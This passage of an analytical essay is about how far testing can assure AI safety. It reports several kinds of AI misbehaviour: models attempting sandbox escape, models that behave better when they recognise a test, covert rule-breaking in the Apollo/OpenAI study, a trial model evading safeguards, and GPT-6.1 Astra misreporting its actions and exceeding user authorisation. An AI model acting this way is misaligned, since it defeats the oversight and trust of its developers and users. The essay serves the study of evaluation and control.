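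The results of both calculations depend on the testers as much as on the model. Testers find fewer weaknesses when few remain, but also when they run out of ideas, and a single new technique can then expose dozens at once. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise developers who speak of existential risk but rely on testing and red teams. Such a risk would call for stricter assurance than aircraft software needs. Red teaming is good at proving that a safeguard is inadequate, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that the safeguard is adequate, and that evidence goes out of date as attackers improve.

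The evidence is somewhat better when developers know who the attacker will be. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape the isolated environments in which it trains models, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Shared errors are a problem when one model checks another, but less so here, because if the attacking models overlook a weakness, a similar model in training may well overlook it too. A more capable model may not, so the test has to be repeated with each generation.

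### A model that recognises the test

Even without an attacker, a test predicts behaviour in service only if the system behaves the same way in both settings. Unlike a brake on a test rig, a language model may detect that a situation is artificial, for instance because a company in the test scenario has an implausible name or the opportunity to cheat is too convenient, and then behave better than it would in service.

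In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made the models more aware of this, and more common when they made them less aware. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests.

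Suppose, for example, that a model misbehaves on one real task in 100 but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 99% of tests. It has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 test tasks without misbehaving. If it does, the 3/t rule would put its failure rate below one in 1,000, although the true rate is one in 100. Only the 30 or so tests that the model did not recognise are evidence about its real behaviour, and 30 clean tests only show that its failure rate is below about one in ten.

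Assessors could correct for this if they knew the recognition rate. The usual way to estimate it is to read the model's reasoning, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down. In its 2026 training guidelines, OpenAI recommends that developers track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers can also build tests from real tasks, which should make the tests harder to recognise. In its account of long-running models, OpenAI reported that improving a model on tests derived from real incidents also made it behave more safely in use.

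### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

A small test may provide more information than its number of failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), from Anthropic, uses the fact that a language model's answers are partly random, so the same query can produce a safe answer 9,999 times and a harmful one once. The chance that a query produces the harmful behaviour is its "elicitation probability". A developer can often estimate this probability even when it is tiny, because the model assigns a probability to each word of a possible answer.

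What matters in a large deployment is mostly the worst queries. The method fits an extreme-value distribution, the kind of curve that hydrologists use for floods, to the highest elicitation probabilities in the test. It then extends the curve to predict how high they will go among many more queries. Here is an invented example in which the number of zeros halves with every tenfold increase in queries:

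| Queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | One in 100,000,000 |
| 1,000 | One in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | One in 100 |
| 100,000 | One in 10 |

A developer who tried 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see no failures. But the developer could still predict from the trend that 100,000 queries would probably include one that fails 10% of the time.

In Anthropic's experiments, the forecasts could predict harmful behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many queries as the test had used. This improves on the 3/t rule, which cannot support a claim much stricter than the size of the test allows. Even so, a popular product can soon exceed the range of the forecasts. A test of 1,000 queries would support forecasts for up to a million, which a service with 10 million requests a day handles in under two and a half hours.

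The method assumes that the test queries resemble the ones users will send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* suggests taking them from past use or a small trial release, but expresses only a hope that past queries are representative for many kinds of risk. An attacker's queries would not resemble them. The paper also gives no uncertainty estimates for its forecasts and does not check, for each one, whether the test had reached the extreme part of the curve. Some of this would improve if developers made forecasts during deployment. They could track the highest elicitation probability as it rose and estimate how much longer the service could run at low risk, much as a regulator sets the length of the next permit. Developers could instead search deliberately for queries that cause failures, which finds worse cases but gives less idea of how often users will meet them.

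### What developers do now

OpenAI has adopted parts of all three methods. It treats research, use by its own employees and release to the public as separate stages, and since the summer of 2026 it has required a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. During research it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. As a model gains wider access, it relies more on the model's own behaviour.

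In a limited, monitored trial, OpenAI let employees use a model designed to work for long periods, and it did things that earlier tests had not revealed. The company suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, retrained the model and added a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause it. It then reran the model on a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be of low severity. Several weeks after restoring limited access, the company had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

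The trial exposed an unknown fault while few people could be harmed, which is what a limit on use should do. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker. OpenAI tested the safeguards on the same incidents that had inspired them, so the result shows little about new kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI also did not say how many tasks the model completed after its return, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from "no serious evasion".

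In September 2026 OpenAI went further with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for the stage in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI proposes that a structured safety argument be written before training starts. Several senior managers could each veto the run, and the people responsible for the run would answer for the argument in their performance reviews, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the run should stop automatically. Records of what agents did should be tamper-proof, which would address one of the weaknesses that the Le Creusot and Cruise cases exposed.

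OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a commentary on the guidelines, thezvi considers them a large improvement on current practice but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The commentary also recommends that developers count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard prevents it. This would be similar to reporting near misses in aviation and would provide many more events to learn from.

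The people who approve a model also work for the company that wants to sell it. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders may accept or reject the advice under the oversight of a board committee. In November the company brought in four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine four claims:

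- Training did not reward models for working against their developers.
- Demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Their reasoning would reveal it if they did.

These claims are more useful than a general assurance of good practice because they are specific enough to turn out false. But thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the assessors have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. OpenAI may also ask them to remove confidential evidence from their reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

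### A model that failed its review

The clearest sign that these reviews can affect a product came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it went beyond what users had authorised without asking. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had improved at persisting with hard tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within bounds.

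OpenAI cancelled a product the day before its developer conference, so it evidently takes the review seriously. But these faults were frequent enough to show up in ordinary tests, and the decision doesn't show that the same tests would catch a fault that appears once in 10 million tasks. OpenAI hopes to train further versions from the same base model, and each will presumably face similar tests. As with medical devices, a pass is weaker evidence when a developer can keep trying new versions until one passes.

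### Narrow uses and resilience

Much of the difficulty disappears when a general-purpose model does one fixed job. An insurer might use a language model to sort incoming letters into ten categories. The insurer knows the hazards, can keep one version of the model, and can have staff check a random sample of letters. If staff check 3,000 letters and find no serious mistakes, the insurer can claim with 95% confidence that the model makes a serious mistake on fewer than one letter in 1,000, as long as the letters stay similar.

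Bloomfield and Rushby accept that statistically valid testing may be enough for such uses when lives are not immediately at stake. They also suggest ways to make the task easier to assure. A model that works only on documents supplied to it has less opportunity to invent things, though one such system, which extracts data from materials science papers, had a precision of only about 90%. To check for racial bias in a decision, the operator can run each case several times, entering a different race each time, and compare the results. Deleting race from the data may not prevent bias, because a model can infer race from a postcode. Bloomfield and Rushby call the reasons these methods provide "admittedly weak", but think the methods could support modest confidence when combined with testing.

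For the general-purpose model itself, they give a larger role to resilience, the ability to limit damage, recover and adapt after a failure. OpenAI similarly concluded from its trial that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour and that developers must be able to pause a model or return to an earlier version. Other organisations can also prepare. For example, a bank can make payments reversible for 24 hours, and a hospital can keep offline copies of its records. These measures make them safer whichever model fails and for whatever reason, and don't require an estimate of the failure rate.

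Resilience is a reasonable substitute for assurance where people can undo the harm, but not where the harm is irreversible or kills thousands. Bloomfield and Rushby rule out this substitution for systems that are too important to fail. In these cases they would use the tools of resilience only to detect early warnings and near misses, so that somebody can impose controls before a dangerous system is developed or deployed.

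OpenAI has since proposed one such control, a limit on capability. Developers would agree how far AI systems may exceed human abilities and raise the limit as confidence in safety methods grows, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Before a model passed a limit, its developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. At the first limit, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the model does. This resembles a staged permit based on capability instead of operating hours, but capability is harder to measure than hours. OpenAI would base the limits partly on how well a model predicts text, a measure that its chief scientist says is hard to compare between laboratories and that misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also does not say who would enforce the limits.
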